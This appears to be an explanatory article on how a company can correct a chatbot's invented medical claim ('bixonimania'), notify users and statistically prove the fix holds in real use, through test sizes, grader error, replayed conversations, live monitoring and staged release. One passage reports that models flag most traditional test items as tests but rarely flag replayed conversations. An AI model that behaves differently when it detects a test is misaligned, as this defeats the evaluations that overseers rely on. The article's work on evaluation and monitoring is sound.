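PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when their chatbots invent answers. The company's lawyers may object that a notice proves it knew about the error, but its test records would also show this in court, and silence would then look worse than a notice. A notice may also prevent the injury that leads to a lawsuit. Application developers can also be made to pay, so they have a reason to want an early warning.

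### A notice about bixonimania

The company should correct the system prompt before it sends anything, since many recipients will go straight back to the chatbot and ask. The message could read:

> **A correction to an answer you received on 14 March**
>
> This message is from [company]. Our chatbot told you that bixonimania is a real eye condition. It is not. A medical researcher invented it in 2024 to see whether chatbots would repeat it, and ours did. [Link to the researcher's account]
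>
> Sore or pink eyelids often come from blepharitis (inflammation of the eyelids), conjunctivitis or an allergy. If yours still bother you, ask a pharmacist, an optometrist or a doctor. Get medical help today if your eye is very painful or your sight has changed.
>
> If you shared our answer with anyone, please send them this correction. We have not checked the other answers you received from us. [Link to ask a question about this correction]

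A health app built on the model should send the notice under its own name, because its users may never have heard of the company that made the model.

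## How can a lab show that the fix worked in use?

A company that tells users it has corrected a false belief in its chatbot needs evidence that the chatbot no longer repeats it. Passing a few dozen held-out tests is a good start, but people may ask about the subject a million times a month, in wordings the testers never tried. Delivering the fix to every user doesn't prove it works either, as regulators found with Tesla's Autopilot.

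### How many clean answers are enough?

Suppose a tester asks *n* independent questions and never gets the falsehood. If the true rate of false answers were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper 95% limit on the error rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Surgeons use the same formula to judge how common a complication could be when they have never seen it, as Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues explained in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

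With a million relevant questions a month, the limits are:

| Clean answers in the test | Upper limit on the error rate | False answers a month that the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. A company can also decide how many false answers it is willing to risk, then calculate how many answers to test. If it will accept a wrong dose of a children's medicine reaching at most 10 people a month, it needs to test 300,000 answers and find none that are false. One false answer raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The company can't discard that answer and start again unless it changes the fix.

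### Repeated questions count for less

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but a model that handles one wording correctly will probably do so again. Survey researchers adjust for this with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of language models' cultural values, also recommends:

effective sample size = number of answers / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

Here *m* is the number of answers to each prompt. The correlation ρ is 0 if answers to the same prompt are unrelated and 1 if they always agree.

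Suppose the tester collects 300 answers by asking 10 prompts 30 times each, and ρ is 0.5. The effective sample size is 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 19. The upper limit is then about 15% instead of 1%, which allows up to 150,000 false answers a month. Asking the same prompts thousands of times would hardly help, because the effective size cannot exceed 10/0.5, or 20. Asking 100 prompts three times each would give an effective size of 150.

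The tester can't estimate ρ from a perfect result, because it contains no errors from which to measure clustering. The usual error bars fail too. Even the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which allows for related questions, gives an error bar of zero when every answer gets the same score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) warns against such formulas for small tests. The company could estimate ρ from answers it collected before the fix, and also report the worst case, in which ρ is 1, the 10 prompts count as only 10 tests, and the limit is about 26%.

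A model's average score doesn't reveal ρ either. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two sets of puzzles. Language models averaged about 83% on both, but they answered the same question more consistently in one set than in the other. NIST also separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on all similar questions. Repeating 10 prompts measures accuracy on those prompts very precisely, but users depend on accuracy across all similar questions.

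### When the grader makes mistakes

Few companies will have people read 30,000 answers, so another model usually does the grading. Let θ be the true share of answers that contain the falsehood. If the grader flags a share q₁ of those answers and correctly passes a share q₀ of the others, the share it flags is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses this equation to show that the raw result is biased unless the grader is perfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) rearranges it to recover the true rate:

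θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the grader misses one false answer in five and never raises a false alarm, the company has to divide its upper limit by 0.8. For the 300 independent clean answers, the limit rises from 10,000 false answers a month to 12,500. For the 300 answers to 10 prompts, it rises from about 15% to 19%.

As with a filter, false alarms can outnumber the real cases when the falsehood is rare. Suppose 0.1% of answers are false and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The formula corrects for this only if the company knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the company assumes 1% but the false-alarm rate is actually 1.1%, the formula gives 0.23%, more than double the true share of false answers. Having people check every flagged answer is safer, and in a test of 30,000 answers they would read about 320.

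False answers that the grader misses are harder to find. The company can give the grader false answers from before the fix and count how many it catches, but those may be too easy to catch. After a partial fix, the remaining errors may only imply the false claim, for instance by advising someone with sore eyelids to buy a screen filter. The grader may also hold the same false belief as the model, so the company should give it the correct facts.

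People also make mistakes when they check claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people and an automated fact-checker agreed on 75% of claims. When OpenAI staff looked into the disagreements, they found that the automated checker tended to spot more real errors than the people did.

### Choosing the questions

A lab's best test questions come from its own conversation logs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and the old model's last answer, and has a new model answer instead. After release, OpenAI checks its forecasts of the new model's behavior against real conversations.

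Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this with about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but one behaviour was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as predicted, mainly because the simulation didn't match the real product closely enough. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming no change from the previous model, though they were usually better for behaviours whose frequency changed a lot. None of the 20 behaviours was repeating a particular false claim.

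A random sample of conversations is also a poor way to study a rare subject. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If people mentioned bixonimania at that rate, only about five in a million replayed messages would mention it. The company should instead search its logs for conversations about the disease, sore eyelids and screen use, and replay those.

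Some of these conversations will already contain the old false answer. Replaying the user's next message to the corrected model shows whether it takes the answer back or goes along with it. OpenAI replays only one answer per conversation because early experiments with more turns did not noticeably improve its forecasts. For a false belief, the company should also run longer conversations in which a second model plays a user who insists on the diagnosis.

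Logs don't cover every user or conversation. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. If a health app uses the model, the app's developer may have to run the tests.

The company also needs questions that don't mention the claim but whose answers depend on it. It could adapt the tasks that Slocum and colleagues used to measure belief depth, by asking the model to program a symptom checker or estimate how many patients an eye clinic should expect.

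An agent might put the falsehood into a patient leaflet without mentioning it in its final message, so testers have to read the files it produces. Replaying an agent's work is difficult because the agent may change files or send messages. When Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, they had another model imitate the agent's tools. They gave this model the original session, the code from that time, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only network access. A judge then mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these resources, the figure was 11.6%. In a test of a factual correction, the imitated search tool could invent a page about bixonimania, so saved copies of real search results would be safer.

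Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models seldom recognise them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the items in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. A true-or-false question about an obscure disease looks like an exam, and might make a model more sceptical than an ordinary complaint about sore eyes would.

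Even a good test set contains far fewer questions than users will ask. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each question was to produce an unwanted answer. The highest of these probabilities increased predictably with the number of questions, which let the researchers forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. They studied behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, so the method may work differently for false beliefs. Their result still suggests paying attention to the wordings most likely to bring out the false belief, as well as to the average across wordings.

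### Checking what else changed

To check for side effects, such as the model doubting real eyelid diseases, the company should count how many answers about related facts changed from right to wrong after the fix, and how many changed from wrong to right. Comparing only the average scores could hide these changes, because they can cancel each other out.

Small side effects can outweigh the benefit because people ask about real diseases much more often than about an invented one. Suppose that each month a fix prevents 50,000 false answers but makes the chatbot doubt a real disease in 1% of 10 million other conversations, causing 100,000 new errors. A test of 300 neighbouring facts that found no errors would not rule this out, since the upper limit on the error rate would still be 1%.

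Ordinary tests can miss the side effects of a single line in a system prompt. In April 2026, Anthropic told its programming tool, Claude Code, to keep most final responses to 100 words or fewer and text between tool uses to 25 words or fewer. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. While investigating users' complaints, staff ran a wider range of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it.

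### Measuring live traffic

To show that a fix worked in use, the company has to count how often the false claim appears in real answers. The *GPT-5 System Card* compares a fixed test with live traffic for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell by 64% from GPT-4o to the main GPT-5 model. In early trials comparing the two models on real traffic, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. In this case, the fixed test was a fairly good predictor of the size of the improvement in real use.

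OpenAI has also published a measure closer to what a recall needs. OpenAI collects conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model, then checks whether a new model repeats that error. Its 2026 system cards report that GPT-5.6 Sol repeated such errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra significantly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. These results combine many claims, so one systematic false belief could persist while the average improves.

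Flagged conversations can also make a useless fix look good. Suppose a model gives a falsehood in 40% of relevant conversations. All the flagged conversations contain it, because users flagged them for it. If the company reran those conversations with the unchanged model, the rate might fall to about 40%. The company should compare the corrected model's answers with new answers from the old model, not with the flagged ones.

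Raw counts from live traffic are misleading too, because news about a hoax makes more people ask about it. The company should divide the number of false answers by the number of relevant questions. Even this rate may fluctuate, since Williams and colleagues found that unwanted behaviours often varied more while a single model was in use than between that model and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of the variation.

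Comparing both versions over the same period avoids this problem. If the falsehood is dangerous, the company shouldn't leave some users with the old version as a control group. It can have the old version answer a sample of the questions users ask the new one, without showing users those answers.

The company also has to measure the same way before and after the fix. Williams and colleagues finalized their grader's instructions before they looked at live results. OpenAI later changed its simulation so much that it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, as it acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's health scores because it had set up the tests incorrectly. A company that keeps its test settings and the original answers can recheck its results after a mistake like this.

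A lab can do most of the counting without anyone reading private conversations. A classifier can label the answers, and the lab can keep only the totals for each version, language and product.

A staged release limits the harm if the fix fails. The company could first give the corrected version to 1% of users, who would ask about 10,000 of the million monthly questions, or 330 a day. One day without a false answer would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.9%, so full release could still produce up to 9,000 false answers a month. A month without a false answer would lower that to 300. After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised gradual releases and waiting periods for changes that might make its models less capable.

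Companies have little established practice to follow. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers for NIST. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, they concluded that best practices and validated methods were still at an early stage.

### Letting outsiders check

To check a fix, an outsider needs the model versions from before and after it, which can be hard to get for ChatGPT. Developers can reach its default model under the name "chat-latest", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT update rolls out GPT-5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations*, but that name doesn't identify a fixed version. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant in May 2026, paying users could keep the old model for only three months. By September, a journalist who had recorded a falsehood in April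 might have had no old model to compare with the new one. Companies could keep retired versions available to approved testers, along with the system prompts and search settings that users had at the time.

Outsiders also lack the company's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations and predicted how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real use to within a factor of about three on average. Their predictions were much worse for behaviours connected with agents. WildChat ends in May 2024, weeks after the first pages about bixonimania appeared, so it probably contains few or no questions about the disease, but it could still provide ordinary questions about sore eyes.

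A published set of test questions becomes less useful over time because companies may train new models on it, and a model can learn the answers without correcting the false belief. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) argues that evaluators should treat questions as leaked as soon as they share them online or send them to a model. By that standard, even a private test of a hosted chatbot works only once. Training on published questions with correct answers might also correct the belief, so a better score could reflect a real fix. Testers can check whether it does by writing new questions, especially indirect ones.

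In August 2026, organisations including the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested a Gemini model in a protected computing environment that hid the questions from Google and the weights from the testers (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Testers could check a factual correction the same way, but they would also need proof that users get the version they tested, with the same prompt and search tools. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* also tests models on hidden data, though its first three tasks concern image analysis.

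### Testing every release

A corrected falsehood can return with a new model, as OpenAI's goblins did, or with a change to the system prompt or search engine. The company should keep a list of the false beliefs it has corrected and test for each of them before every release, using some new questions each time. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

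As a company tracks more falsehoods, more changes will appear by chance. In its forecasts for GPT-5.6, OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for the number of comparisons. A company that tracked 20 falsehoods this way should expect about two false alarms per release. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can adjust for the number of comparisons. The company can also repeat any surprising result with new questions before it acts.

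### Evidence for each remedy

| Remedy | What would count as success | What this evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Thousands of varied questions get the right answer with the new line, and the falsehood returns without it | Products whose developers write their own prompts |
| Added source | On real questions, the chatbot searches, finds the correct page and follows it | False answers when search is off |
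| Filter | On live traffic, few false answers get through and the filter blocks few true ones | Advice that relies on the claim without stating it |
| Knowledge editing | With search and prompt patches off, direct and indirect answers are right and neighbouring facts stay the same | A suppressed belief that returns after later training |
| Fine-tuning on the truth | The correction also holds in long conversations and agents' work | Damage to subjects that nobody tested |
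| Unlearning | The falsehood stays away after further training on harmless text, and a true answer replaces it | New errors on distant subjects |
| Training a new model on filtered text | The new model passes the old tests and new ones without any patches | False pages that it later finds through search |
| Rollback | The older version passes the same tests, and logs show that nobody still uses the faulty one | Other errors that the older version brings back |
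| Withdrawal | The company's servers receive no more requests for the faulty version | Downloaded copies and models built from them |
| Telling users | People who received the notice believe the claim less than similar people still waiting for it | People who heard the falsehood from someone else |
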